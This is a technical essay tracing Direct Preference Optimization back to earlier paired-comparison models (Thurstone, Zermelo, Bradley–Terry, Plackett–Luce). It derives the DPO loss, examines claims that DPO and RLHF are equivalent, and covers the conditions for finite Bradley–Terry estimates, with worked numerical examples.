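# How Direct Preference Optimization relates to earlier theory of learning from comparisons

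## Learning from comparisons before DPO

Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) trains a language model on pairs of responses to the same prompt, each pair labelled with the response that a person or another model preferred. Training raises the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) presented the method as a simpler substitute for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the two-stage procedure then in general use. Psychologists and statisticians had modelled paired comparisons since the 1920s, and most of what DPO assumes about human judgment comes from their work.

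### Why people compare instead of scoring

Asking people to score a response out of ten has problems that statisticians working with food tasters had recognised by the early 1950s. Bradley (1953), in *Some Statistical Methods in Taste Testing and Quality Evaluation*, pointed out that nothing guarantees that the members of a panel will use a scale in the same way. One taster may spread scores over the whole range while another uses only part of it, and two tasters with equally wide ranges may centre them differently. A sample's score also depends on which other samples are tasted with it. Bradley quotes Harrison and Elder, who called the numerical scale a "rubber yardstick" because a wide gap between two samples would shrink once a third, better sample joined them. Paired comparisons avoid these problems because the judge only has to say which of two things is better.

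Annotators today have the same habits. *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, a 2026 study of aesthetic judgments, had annotators both rate and compare. Their average ratings ranged from 2.30 for one annotator to 3.65 for another, and their share of extreme ratings (1 or 5) ranged from 10% to 81%. Each annotator's ranking correlated with the group's at between 0.71 and 0.87 under rating and between 0.78 and 0.92 under comparison. This is a modest gain, and results may differ for judgments of text. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, found comparisons easier for people "in some domains" and as useful for learning what people wanted. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, still give ease as the main attraction of comparisons.

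A choice between two responses does not record whether the winner was slightly better or far better. *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (2025) argues that this loss matters and that asking for strength of preference adds little time. Labellers who also put a value on each preference reported taking roughly 6–10% longer per sample. Anyone who collects only choices has to infer the strength of preference another way, and the classical method is to infer it from how often people disagree.

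### From handwriting to rankings

If 95% of people prefer A to B and only 55% prefer A to C, A presumably leads B by more than it leads C. Thurstone's 1927 paper *A Law of Comparative Judgment* turned this idea into a method of measurement. An observer's impression of how good a specimen of handwriting is, for example, varies from one occasion to the next. Thurstone defined the scale so that the impressions of any one specimen follow a normal distribution. When comparing two specimens, the observer picks the one that seems better at that moment, so the proportion of choices determines the distance between the means of the two distributions. In the simplest case, where impressions of all specimens vary independently and by the same amount, an 80% preference for A over B puts A about 1.2 standard deviations above B.

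Thurstone meant this for one observer judging many times. He thought it would usually apply to a group too, as long as the judges did not split into groups that liked or disliked particular features of what they were judging. Language-model developers pool the judgments of many annotators, so they depend on this condition more than he did.

A year later the mathematician Ernst Zermelo reached a very similar model from chess. He wanted to rate the players in tournaments where some pairs had met more often than others. As Glickman, in *Introductory note to 1928*, describes it, Zermelo gave each player r a positive strength u_r, set the probability that r defeats s at

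u_r / (u_r + u_s),

and chose the strengths that made the actual results most probable. That is maximum-likelihood estimation, then still a young idea. Hardly anyone followed it up for some 25 years. Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry rediscovered the formula in 1952, apparently without knowing of Zermelo, and it now bears their names.

Bradley and Terry also recommended taking logarithms of the strengths, in a passage that *Was the Rasch model Almost the Zermelo model?* reprints, because the logarithms lie on a linear scale. Machine learning uses the formula in this form. Write r for the logarithm of a strength and call it a reward. The Bradley–Terry model then states that

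P(A beats B) = exp(r_A) / (exp(r_A) + exp(r_B)) = σ(r_A − r_B),

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability. A gap of zero gives 50%. A gap of log 4, about 1.39, gives 1/(1 + 1/4), an 80% chance of winning, and doubling the gap to log 16 gives about 94%. Only the difference counts: adding the same constant to both rewards leaves every probability as it was.

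Thurstone's model uses the normal curve where the Bradley-Terry model uses the logistic curve. *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (Hamilton, Tawn and Firth, 2023) notes that the two usually give very similar fits in practice. The choice between them depends mostly on convenience and on what each can be derived from. In 1959, R. Duncan Luce derived the logistic version from an axiom about how choice probabilities behave when the set of options changes.

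Luce's axiom covers choices from more than two options, and so it leads to a model of whole rankings, which Robin Plackett also derived in 1975. In the Plackett–Luce model a person builds a ranking from the top, choosing the best item from the full set, then the best of what remains, and so on. Each choice falls on an item in proportion to its strength. Csiszár (2010), in *EM algorithms for permutation models*, sets out the general formula, which in the notation of rewards is

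P(1 ≻ 2 ≻ … ≻ K) = ∏ₖ exp(r_k) / (exp(r_k) + exp(r_(k+1)) + … + exp(r_K)),

with the product running over the positions k from 1 to K, and the sign ≻ meaning "ranks above". For three items of strengths 4, 2 and 1, the ranking in that order has probability 4/7 × 2/3, or about 38%. With two items the formula is Bradley–Terry again.

In *Paired Comparisons*, Bradley (1982) reported from long experience in food technology and consumer testing that the model usually fits people's judgments. When it did not, one of the products often had some characteristic that the others lacked. But a good fit to pooled data can hide differences between judges. Bradley retells an example from the 1952 paper in which two judges compared roast pork from hogs on three diets, five times for each pair of diets. One judge preferred the first diet in one comparison out of ten, and the other preferred it in seven out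 of ten. Pooled, the three diets won 8, 12 and 10 of their 20 comparisons each, which looks like near-indifference and describes neither judge.

### Two-stage RLHF, 2017 to 2022

The Bradley–Terry formula, which had been used to rate pork, can also help train machines if a neural network supplies the rewards. Christiano and colleagues did this with simulated robots and Atari games. People watched two clips of the agent's behaviour, each one or two seconds long, and picked the better one. A network learned to assign rewards that explained these choices under the formula. A reinforcement-learning algorithm, which improves behaviour by trial and error, then trained the agent to maximise the predicted reward. About an hour of human time was enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip.

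They changed the formula only by assuming a 10% chance that the person answers at random, reasoning that people still make mistakes however wide the gap in quality. They also kept collecting comparisons of the agent's latest behaviour during training, and found that this stopped the agent from exploiting weaknesses in the learned reward.

Ziegler and colleagues brought the procedure to language models in 2019. Stiennon and colleagues used it for summarisation in 2020, and Ouyang and colleagues for following instructions in 2022. Let x be a prompt and y a response. A policy is a language model viewed as assigning a probability π(y|x) to every response it might give. The reference policy, π_ref, is the fixed model from which training starts, normally one that developers have already fine-tuned on good examples. The preference probability p(y ≻ y′|x) is the true probability that a randomly drawn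 annotator prefers y to y′ for prompt x. This definition does not depend on a reward function. The Bradley–Terry model adds the assumption that some reward function r(x, y) satisfies p(y ≻ y′|x) = σ(r(x, y) − r(x, y′)).

In the account that Rafailov and colleagues give of this pipeline, the reference policy writes two responses to each prompt and annotators choose between them. Call the preferred one y_w and the rejected one y_l, for winner and loser. Developers then fit a reward model by minimising

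L(r) = −E[ log σ( r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l) ) ],

where E stands for the average over the dataset. This is the logistic loss. A pair adds little to it when the reward model puts the winner well ahead (0.22 for a lead of log 4) and much more when it has the order wrong (1.61 for a deficit of log 4). Minimising it is the same as choosing the rewards under which the annotators' choices were most probable, which is what Zermelo did with chess results.

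The second stage trains the policy to maximise the KL-regularised objective,

E[ r(x, y) ] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref),

where the responses y now come from the policy under training. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one distribution lies from another. It is the average of log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) over responses drawn from π, so it is zero when the two policies agree and grows as π favours responses that π_ref would rarely give. A policy that drops half of the reference policy's probability and doubles the rest, for instance, has a divergence of log 2, about 0.69. The number β sets the price of departure, and a larger β keeps the policy nearer the reference. Developers pay this price for a reason: the reward model has only seen responses like those of the reference policy, and its scores become unreliable elsewhere. The penalty also keeps the policy from collapsing onto a few high-scoring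 answers.

This second stage takes most of the computation. Text consists of discrete tokens, so developers cannot simply differentiate the objective through the sampled response. They use reinforcement learning instead, usually proximal policy optimisation (PPO). Throughout training, the policy has to generate new responses, the reward model has to score them, and the reference policy has to supply probabilities for the penalty. The resulting gradient estimates can be very noisy. The standard remedy is to learn another function that predicts the expected reward, but this function can itself be hard to train.

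### The DPO loss and what its authors claimed

DPO replaces both stages with one loss on the policy:

L(π) = −E[ log σ( β log(π(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_w|x)) − β log(π(y_l|x)/π_ref(y_l|x)) ) ].

The DPO loss is the reward-model loss above with β log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) in place of r(x, y). This substitution follows from the exact solution of the KL-regularised objective. The substituted term is the implicit reward of a response, which is positive if training has made the response more probable than it was under the reference policy and negative if less. The margin is the implicit reward of the preferred response minus that of the rejected one. Every margin is zero at the start of training, because the policy and the reference are then the same model, and training pushes the margins up.

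The scale of β is easy to misjudge. When β is 0.1, a margin of log 4 requires the odds of the preferred response against the rejected one to rise by a factor of 4¹⁰, or roughly a million. Spread over a hundred-token response, this is only about 15% more probability per token.

DPO is also offline, meaning that the dataset is complete before training begins and nobody judges responses from the policy being trained. The compared responses come from a sampling distribution, μ, which is ideally the reference policy. Rafailov and colleagues recommend this, but they expected people to reuse public datasets and did so themselves. Their summarisation data came from a different but similarly trained model. Their dialogue data came from an unknown model, and they built a reference policy by fine-tuning on the preferred responses.

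*Direct Preference Optimization: Your Language Model Is Secretly a Reward Model* claimed that DPO optimises the same objective as two-stage RLHF, without reinforcement learning and without loss of generality. The experiments used models of up to 6 billion parameters. On summaries of Reddit posts, with GPT-4 as judge, DPO's output beat the human-written reference summaries about 61% of the time and PPO's about 57%. Human raters preferred DPO's summaries to PPO's in 58% of comparisons. In a smaller task, continuing film reviews in a positive tone, a classifier served as the true reward, so the methods could be compared by the reward they achieved at each level of KL divergence. DPO achieved a higher reward than PPO at every level, even when PPO had access to the true reward. Since no method can beat the optimum of that objective, PPO must have stopped short of it. The result is good evidence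 that DPO is easier to optimise, but it is rather little evidence about whether the two methods agree when preferences come from people and no true reward is available to check against.

DPO and its close relatives are still widely used for open models. In the online textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert names Llama 3 Instruct and Tülu 3 among the models trained this way and describes the preference data built for SmolLM3 and Olmo 3, both released in 2025. Lambert writes that reinforcement learning does slightly better in controlled comparisons, but that developers keep using DPO because it is simple and lets them try out new data quickly.

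In the SmolLM3 and Olmo 3 data, the preferred responses come from a large model and the rejected ones from a small model of the same family. This differs greatly from Thurstone's example of an observer comparing two specimens of handwriting, but the loss is the same. The course slides for Stanford's *Machine Learning from Human Preferences* describe DPO as Bradley–Terry maximum likelihood with policy log-ratios as the utilities, and add that "all techniques from this chapter directly apply". The techniques may apply, but the theorems behind them have conditions. As Pukdee and colleagues observe, the usual analyses of Bradley–Terry estimation assume that true scores exist. The equivalence between DPO and RLHF also depends on what the policy can represent and which responses the data contain. This leaves open which of the earlier guarantees hold when developers minimise the DPO loss on a fixed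 dataset.

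## Rewriting the reward as a policy

Rafailov and colleagues justify replacing the reward with a policy's log-ratio by solving the second stage of RLHF exactly, then rearranging the solution to express the reward in terms of the policy. The algebra is short, and most of it is older than language models.

### The best policy for a given reward

Take one prompt x and a known reward r, and suppose that the policy may be any distribution over responses. The KL-regularised objective for this prompt is

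Σ_y π(y|x) [ r(x, y) − β log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) ].

Since r equals β log exp(r/β), the two terms combine into one logarithm:

−β Σ_y π(y|x) log( π(y|x) / [π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/β)] ).

The product in the denominator would be a probability distribution over responses if it added up to one. Its actual sum is

Z(x) = Σ_y π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/β),

and dividing by this sum gives a proper distribution:

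π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x).

Written in terms of π*, the objective becomes

β log Z(x) − β KL(π ‖ π*).

The policy now appears only in the KL divergence, which is never negative and is zero only when π and π* are the same. So π* is the one best policy, and its score is β log Z(x). π* is the reference policy with each probability multiplied by exp(r/β) and the results rescaled to add up to one.

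Suppose that a prompt has only three possible responses, with rewards of 0, log 2 and log 4, and that β is 1.

| Response | π_ref | Reward r | π_ref × exp(r) | π* | log(π*/π_ref) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.263 | −0.642 |
| Second | 0.3 | log 2 ≈ 0.693 | 0.6 | 0.316 | 0.051 |
| Third | 0.2 | log 4 ≈ 1.386 | 0.8 | 0.421 | 0.744 |

Here Z is 0.5 + 0.6 + 0.8 = 1.9, so the optimal policy scores log 1.9, or about 0.642. The reference policy scores 0.485, its average reward, because it has no penalty. A policy that always gives the third response has a reward of 1.386 and a penalty of log(1/0.2), or about 1.609, so it scores about -0.223.

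### Where the solution comes from

Physicists know this result as the Gibbs variational principle. Of all the probability distributions over the states of a physical system, the one that minimises average energy minus temperature times entropy gives each state a probability proportional to exp(−energy/temperature). Replacing the energy with minus the reward, the temperature with β and the entropy with minus the KL divergence gives the formula for π*. Physicists call Z the partition function, and papers on DPO use the same name.

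Reinforcement learning researchers were using the formula well before DPO. Rafailov and colleagues credit it to work going back to Jan Peters and Stefan Schaal's 2007 paper on reward-weighted regression, a method for robot control. In these methods, the robot tries actions, and supervised learning refits the policy to them, giving more weight to those that received higher rewards. When the weights are exponential in the reward, the refitted policy approximates π*. In 2017, Natasha Jaques and colleagues applied the KL penalty to models that generate sequences, an approach they called KL-control in later work.

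Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, interpret the formula as Bayes' rule. The reference policy is the prior, exp(r/β) acts as the likelihood, and π* is the posterior. In the example, the prior is (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) and the likelihoods are in the ratio 1 : 2 : 4. Maximising the KL-regularised objective then amounts to variational inference, a standard way of approximating a posterior. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) repeats the proof for black-box agents and describes it as already familiar from variational inference.

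In the Bayesian reading, the KL penalty does more than guard against a faulty reward model. Korbak and colleagues point out that without it the policy would collapse onto the highest-reward response, even if the reward captured human preferences perfectly. They also separate the choice of a target distribution from the method of approximating it. DPO, which appeared a year later, fits this division well because it keeps the target of RLHF and changes the method. Korbak and colleagues admit that the Bayesian reading gives little help with choosing β.

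Even with a finished reward model, nobody can calculate π* directly from this formula, because computing Z(x) means adding up a term for every possible response. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷⁰ possible responses of a hundred tokens.

### From the solution to the loss

DPO avoids Z(x) by solving the formula for the reward instead. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

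r(x, y) = β log(π*(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) + β log Z(x).

The last term is still out of reach, but it is the same for every response to the prompt. The Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards, so the term cancels:

p(y ≻ y′|x) = σ( β log(π*(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) − β log(π*(y′|x)/π_ref(y′|x)) ).

In the table, the log-ratios of the third and first responses differ by 0.744 + 0.642 = 1.386. This equals the original reward gap of log 4, so the formula gives the correct preference probability of 80%.

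The preference probabilities now depend on one unknown, the policy π*. Replacing π* with the policy under training and maximizing the probability of the annotators' choices gives the DPO loss. No second stage is necessary, because every policy is already the optimum for its own implicit reward. If the reward is β log(π/π_ref), each term of Z is π_ref × π/π_ref = π. These terms sum to 1, so Z is 1 and the formula for the optimum returns π itself. Lambert, in *Direct Alignment Algorithms*, a chapter of the textbook on RLHF, thinks people often miss that DPO fits a reward model and obtains the policy at the same time.

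The calculation for each pair needs four log-probabilities, two from the policy and two from the reference. The reference never changes, so developers can compute its log-probabilities before training starts. According to Lambert, this halves peak memory.

### What a training step does

Let u be the margin of a pair. The slope of −log σ(u) is −σ(−u), so the gradient of the DPO loss is

∇L = −β E[ σ(−u) ( ∇ log π(y_w|x) − ∇ log π(y_l|x) ) ].

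A training step moves against the gradient, which raises the log-probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one. The factor σ(−u) sets the weight of the pair. It equals the probability that the current implicit reward assigned to the choice the annotator did not make. A pair that the implicit reward has the wrong way round by log 4 gets a weight of 0.8, and one that it has right by the same amount gets 0.2. Since margins start at zero, every weight starts at one half, however badly the reference policy ranks the pair. (In the appendix where they derive this gradient, Rafailov and colleagues swap the two responses by mistake, but the formula in their main text is correct.)

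The weight matters in practice. Rafailov and colleagues tried training without it, raising the log-probability of preferred responses and lowering that of rejected ones. The resulting model repeated the word "when" over and over on the Reddit summaries. They attributed this to lowering probabilities without limit, which the weight in DPO restrains.

The weight also determines where training should stop. Suppose many annotators compare the same two responses and a share p of them prefer y. Their choices push the margin m of y over y′ up with total force p σ(−m), and the other annotators' choices push it down with force (1 − p) σ(m). These forces balance exactly when σ(m) = p. If 80% prefer y, training should bring the margin to log 4.

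### Rewards that differ only by prompt

The cancellation of Z(x) reflects a limit on what comparisons can reveal. Rafailov and colleagues call two reward functions equivalent if r(x, y) − r′(x, y) = f(x) for some function f of the prompt alone. This sorts all reward functions into classes. Within a class, one reward may exceed another by 5 on the first prompt and by 12 on the second, so long as the amount is the same for every response to a given prompt. Two lemmas follow:

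- Equivalent rewards give the same preference probabilities under the Bradley–Terry and Plackett–Luce models (Lemma 1).
- Equivalent rewards have the same optimal policy under the KL-regularised objective (Lemma 2).

Comparisons cannot determine f(x), a constant added to every reward for the prompt x. This was already known from the theory of comparisons, where statisticians usually fix the constant by convention. The constant is harmless here because the optimal policy does not depend on it. Adding f(x) to every reward multiplies the numerator and denominator of the formula for π* by the same number.

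Theorem 1 also shows that every class contains a reward of the form β log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) for some policy π, if β is positive and the reference policy gives every response a positive probability. Subtracting β log Z(x) from any reward in the class gives this reward. In the example, this means subtracting log 1.9 from 0, log 2 and log 4, which gives the last column of the table.

Each class has only one such member. If the implicit rewards of two policies π and π′ differed by f(x), then π′ would equal π × exp(f(x)/β). Each policy's probabilities sum to one over all responses, so the multiplier must be one and f(x) must be zero. DPO therefore needs no convention to fix the free constant.

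This is the basis for the claim that DPO works "without loss of generality". The theorem guarantees that a suitable distribution exists, but a given neural network may not be able to represent it. The logarithm in the implicit reward comes from the KL penalty, and other penalties lead to other formulas. The derivation also treats a whole response as a single choice.

Because the constant is arbitrary, implicit rewards on different prompts are not comparable. A response with an implicit reward of 2 on one prompt may be worse than a response with an implicit reward of 1 on another. Similarly, if two chess leagues never play each other, their ratings do not show which league has the stronger players.

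The constant can also add noise to PPO's gradient estimates. Rafailov and colleagues identify β log Z(x) as the soft value of the reference policy, a measure of how much reward is attainable on that prompt. The implicit reward already omits this term.

### Does the best policy have to favour the preferred response?

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, argue that the derivation hides an assumption. On their account, DPO and RLHF optimise the same objective if and only if the optimal policy π* gives the preferred response of every pair a higher probability than the rejected one. By the formula for π*, this requires

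log(π_ref(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_l|x)) > −(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l))/β.

A reference policy that favours the rejected response strongly enough will violate this condition.

We can test the claim on the three-response example by changing only the reference policy, to (0.8, 0.15, 0.05), which strongly favours the worst response. The products π_ref × exp(r) are now 0.8, 0.3 and 0.2, Z is 1.3, and the optimum is about (0.615, 0.231, 0.154). The probabilities are in the reverse order of the rewards, so all three pairs violate the condition.

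The substitution still works because the derivation doesn't depend on the order in which π* ranks the responses. The log-ratios are −0.262, 0.431 and 1.124, which are log 2 apart as before, and the formula gives an 80% chance that an annotator prefers the third response to the first. Two-stage RLHF has the same optimum, since with enough comparisons its first stage recovers the same reward gaps and its second stage has only one maximiser.

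Yang and colleagues concede in their appendices that the substitution holds whichever response π* favours, and that RLHF would favour the rejected response in the same cases. They still argue that DPO keeps raising the margin past the point where RLHF would stop, because the DPO loss always falls when the margin rises. To prove that the loss falls, they start from π* and show that raising the log-ratio of the preferred response to the rejected one lowers the loss.

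That proof covers only the comparisons that the preferred response won. In the example, 20% of annotators choose the first response over the third, and the population loss includes their choices too. Raising the margin from log 4 to log 9 lowers the loss on the majority's choices from 0.223 to 0.105 but raises the loss on the minority's choices from 1.609 to 2.303, so the average over all annotators rises from 0.500 to 0.545. The population loss is lowest at log 4, which is also the margin that RLHF reaches.

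The argument also contradicts the other half of the theorem. Its calculation does not depend on the reference policy, so if the argument were sound, DPO and RLHF would differ even when the condition holds. When a dataset has only one label for each pair, as real datasets often do, a flexible policy can increase the margin without limit. But a flexible reward model fitted to the same labels will also increase its reward gap without limit, whichever response the reference policy favours.

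The paper is also right that a policy can have a low DPO loss, even the lowest possible, and still be more likely to produce the rejected response than the preferred one. The loss measures how much the policy has shifted towards the preferred response relative to the reference policy. If the reference policy strongly favours the rejected response, even a large shift can leave the preferred response less likely. A falling DPO loss therefore doesn't show that the model now favours the preferred responses.

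Yuan, Yu and colleagues (2026) call the same effect "premature satisfaction" in *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-based Preference Optimization*. In their example β is 1, and the log-ratio of the preferred to the rejected response is −3 under the reference policy and −1 under the trained policy. The trained policy still favours the rejected response, yet the margin is already 2 and the weight on the pair has dropped from 0.5 to 0.119. Whether this is premature depends on how many annotators choose the preferred response. A margin of 2 corresponds to 88% of them, and if that is the actual share, the trained policy's log-ratio of −1 is optimal under the KL-regularised objective.

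Developers who want a different outcome can change β. In the second example, lowering it from 1 to 0.25 moves the optimum to (0.05, 0.15, 0.8), which is the reference policy with its probabilities in reverse order. At β = 1, both DPO and RLHF heavily penalize moving away from the reference policy.

### How often models rank pairs correctly

Chen, Malladi and colleagues had already measured the effect in *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024). They defined ranking accuracy as the share of pairs in which the policy gives the preferred response the higher probability. This differs from the accuracy of the implicit reward, which compares how much each response's probability has risen relative to the reference policy. Most of the preference-tuned models they tested, from 2023 and early 2024, had a ranking accuracy below 60% on common datasets. On validation data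 from AlpacaFarm, a collection of instructions and responses, four such models ranked only 40–42% of pairs correctly, or 53–54% after an adjustment for length.

Some of this is what the theory predicts. Chen and colleagues derived the ratio of probabilities at the optimum,

π*(y_w|x)/π*(y_l|x) = π_ref(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_l|x) × (p/(1 − p))^(1/β),

where p is the share of raters who prefer y_w. For the third and first responses in the example with the poor reference policy, this is 1/16 × 4 = 1/4. They presented the formula as the optimum of DPO and RLHF alike, two years before the dispute about equivalence.

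Chen and colleagues then calculated how accurate each of the four models would be at that optimum. Without the length adjustment, the median over a range of values of β was between 93% and 99%, so the models fell far short of their objective's optimum. These ideal figures are probably too high, because where all raters agreed, they entered a share just below 1, and when β is small such a share overturns almost any ranking by the reference policy.

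Chen and colleagues trained GPT-2, Pythia 2.8B and Llama 2 7B with DPO on Anthropic's data about helpful and harmless responses. In the Pythia run they report in most detail, training had corrected fewer than 10% of the pairs that the reference policy ranked wrongly by the time the validation loss reached its lowest point. Most of the improvement came from widening the margins on pairs that the reference policy already ranked correctly.

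They also worked out how low the loss on a pair must be for the policy to rank it correctly. The threshold is −log σ(βc), where c is the log-ratio of the rejected to the preferred response under the reference policy. For the third and first responses in the second example, c is log 16 and the threshold is about 0.061. At the optimum, the loss when an annotator prefers the third response is 0.223, which is above the threshold. To rank the third response first, the policy would have to overstate the share of annotators who prefer it, implying at least 94% when the actual share is 80%.

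Ranking accuracy is also a poor measure of the quality of a model's output, and Chen and colleagues do not recommend using it as one. The probability of a response is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so long responses tend to have low probabilities however good they are. Early in training, ranking accuracy rose together with the win rate, which is how often GPT-4 preferred the model's responses to a baseline's. Later, as the weights moved further from the reference model's, ranking accuracy kept rising while the win rate fell.

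### Changing the objective

Yang and colleagues found that 45.5% of pairs violated their condition for Llama-3-8B-Instruct at β = 0.1. The reward gap divided by β averaged only 0.20, whereas the log-ratios under the reference policy had a standard deviation of almost 47. The average reward gap was therefore 0.02, which corresponds to a 50.5% preference under the Bradley–Terry model. Because the reward gaps were so small, most of the violations were pairs in which the reference policy already favoured the rejected response. Larger reward gaps would still leave some pairs in violation, since at β = 0.1 even an 80% preference shifts the log-ratio by only 13.9, well below the standard deviation of 47.

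Their remedy, Constrained Preference Optimization (CPO), adds a bonus to the RLHF objective for favouring preferred responses. The loss that results is the DPO loss with

γ (1/π_ref(y_w|x) + 1/π_ref(y_l|x))

subtracted from the margin, where γ sets the strength of the bonus. The policy then needs a wider margin to reach the same loss, especially when the reference policy finds either response unlikely. Take the third and first responses under the poor reference policy, with γ at the 0.25 that Yang and colleagues used. The subtracted term is about 5.3, and by their formula the optimum makes the third response some 50 times as likely as the first, compared with a quarter as likely under DPO. So CPO pursues a different goal from RLHF, and a developer has to want that goal. For responses of several hundred tokens the reciprocals would be astronomically large, so the formula also needs some rescaling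 before anyone can use it.

CPO did somewhat better than DPO on two benchmarks in which a language model judges the responses. Its length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was 26.6%, compared with DPO's 25.1%. On Arena-Hard it scored 32.6% to DPO's 28.9%, and the 90% confidence intervals did not quite overlap. SimPO, a method that drops the reference policy, scored between them on both benchmarks, with 25.9% and 30.0%.

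Yuan and colleagues make a smaller change. Their method, HyPO, treats the reference policy as neutral wherever it favours the rejected response. They estimate that this applies to roughly 45% of pairs in the UltraFeedback dataset, even when the reference policy has already had preference training. They report an average relative improvement of 41.2% over DPO. Yang and colleagues tested a similar clipping rule and found that it scored lower than CPO on AlpacaEval 2 with a newer judge, at 23.9% against 34.0%.

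CPO had its largest advantage when Yang and colleagues deliberately damaged the reference policy. They fine-tuned Llama-3-8B-Instruct on rejected responses from 20%, 30% or 40% of the data, then trained it with DPO or CPO on the rest. DPO's length-adjusted win rates were between 15% and 17%, and CPO's were between 24% and 28%. This is good evidence that DPO depends heavily on its reference policy, but it is not evidence that DPO differs from RLHF. None of the runs applied two-stage RLHF to the same damaged model, and the KL penalty would have tied the RLHF policy to the bad reference too.

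## DPO as maximum likelihood for the Bradley–Terry model

The DPO loss is the negative log-likelihood of a Bradley–Terry model parameterized by a policy's probabilities instead of rewards. If the policy class is tabular, meaning that it can represent every distribution over responses, each set of finite reward gaps corresponds to exactly one policy. Changing parameters in this way doesn't change the maximum of the likelihood, so DPO and an ordinary Bradley–Terry fit reach the same preference probabilities, whatever the value of β. But β determines how far the policy moves from the reference policy, because a reward gap of g between two responses changes the log of their probability ratio by g/β.

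Rafailov and colleagues inferred that DPO shares statistical properties with Bradley–Terry estimation, such as consistency "under suitable assumption of the preference data distribution". A consistent estimate converges to the truth as the amount of data grows. Statisticians have identified such assumptions, and language-model data often violate them.

### When a finite estimate exists

If A has beaten B in all ten of their comparisons, a larger reward gap in A's favor always makes that result more likely, so there is no finite maximum-likelihood estimate.

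The general condition uses a graph with a dot for each item and, for each comparison, an arrow from the winner to the loser. Han, Lu and Xu (2026) give the condition in its modern form in *Convergence analysis of a family of Zermelo-type iterations for the Bradley–Terry model*. A finite and unique estimate exists if and only if the graph is strongly connected, meaning that one can follow the arrows from any item to any other. Equivalently, however the items are split into two groups, each group must have at least one win over the other. Bong and Rinaldo (2021), in *Generalized Results for the Existence and Consistency of the MLE*, credit the proof to Zermelo and to a 1957 paper by L. R. Ford Jr.

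To see why the condition is necessary, suppose a group of items has beaten some outsiders and never lost to one. Adding the same amount to every reward in the group doesn't change the probabilities of comparisons within the group or among the outsiders, but it makes each win over an outsider more probable. The likelihood keeps rising as the amount grows, so it has no maximum. If the group has never been compared with the outsiders, the addition doesn't change the likelihood, and infinitely many estimates fit equally well. *Ranking in the generalized Bradley-Terry models when the strong connection condition fails* (2014) makes this second argument in terms of strengths, where doubling every strength in the group leaves the likelihood unchanged.

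Two responses that annotators compare only with each other meet the condition if each has won at least once. This is impossible with one label and often doesn't happen with a few. If all the annotators of a pair agree, the estimated gap is infinite. The table gives the probability of such agreement.

| Annotators per pair | True preference 60% | True preference 80% | True preference 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
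| 1 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 52% | 68% | 91% |
| 3 | 28% | 52% | 86% |
| 5 | 9% | 33% | 77% |
| 10 | 0.6% | 11% | 60% |

Rankings do not solve the problem, because every arrow points from a higher-ranked response to a lower-ranked one. An annotator who ranks nine responses supplies 36 comparisons, but no path leads from the worst response back to the best.

Extra labels don't help either if a program supplies them. *Larger or Smaller Reward Margins to Select Preferences for Alignment?* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes the typical DPO dataset as one labelled by a reward model. The response with the higher reward is always labelled as preferred, so labelling the pair again would give the same result. The label also discards the size of the gap. In one of the paper's examples, the reward model scored a wrong answer 6.2 above the right one, while the policy's implicit reward put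 the right answer ahead by 5.5. DPO would give this mislabelled pair a weight of σ(5.5), or 0.996, which is almost the maximum.

So far each response has counted as a separate item with its own reward. A neural network instead shares its parameters across all prompts and responses, so the relevant condition is the one Albert and Anderson published for logistic regression in 1984. *The existence of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry model* connects this condition to the Bradley–Terry model. The estimate is infinite if some setting of the parameters ranks every compared pair correctly. If the reward is a weighted sum of features, and there are more features than comparisons, some choice of weights nearly always puts every preferred response ahead by exactly 1. Doubling the weights doubles every gap and lowers the loss, and this can be repeated without limit. Large language models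 have far more parameters than their preference datasets have comparisons, so the same probably applies to them.

### When one response always wins

Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, showed how an infinite reward gap affects the policy. At the optimum, the ratio of the probability of y′ to that of y equals the same ratio under the reference policy multiplied by exp(−g/β), where g is the reward of y minus the reward of y′. β affects this ratio when the gap is finite. If the gap is log 4 and the reference policy favours neither response, y′ is a quarter as likely as y when β is 1 and 87% as likely when β is 10. But if every annotator prefers y, the fitted gap is infinite and the ratio is zero for every β, so the KL penalty has no influence on how these two responses compare. The same happens if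 80% of people prefer y but the few annotators in the dataset all happen to prefer it.

"A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences" compares DPO with its own alternative, IPO, on a bandit problem with no prompts and three actions, *a*, *b* and *c*. The policy had one adjustable number for each action. The dataset compared each pair once: *a* beat *b*, *b* beat *c*, and *a* beat *c*. After 18,000 steps of minimising the DPO loss, the policy chose *a* almost every time at every value of β tested, and the curves were nearly identical across ten random seeds. The IPO policy stayed close to the reference policy when β was large.

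In a second experiment, an action that never won ended with a probability near zero, again at every β. The printed dataset contains only one win of a over b and one of b over a, which would leave the probability of c about where it started. It is presumably a misprint for a dataset in which c lost at least once. The theoretical point holds either way, because an action that has lost and never won violates the condition for a finite estimate. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues expect such actions to be much more common in practice than actions that beat all the others. When there are many possible responses and few comparisons, some responses will appear once and lose.

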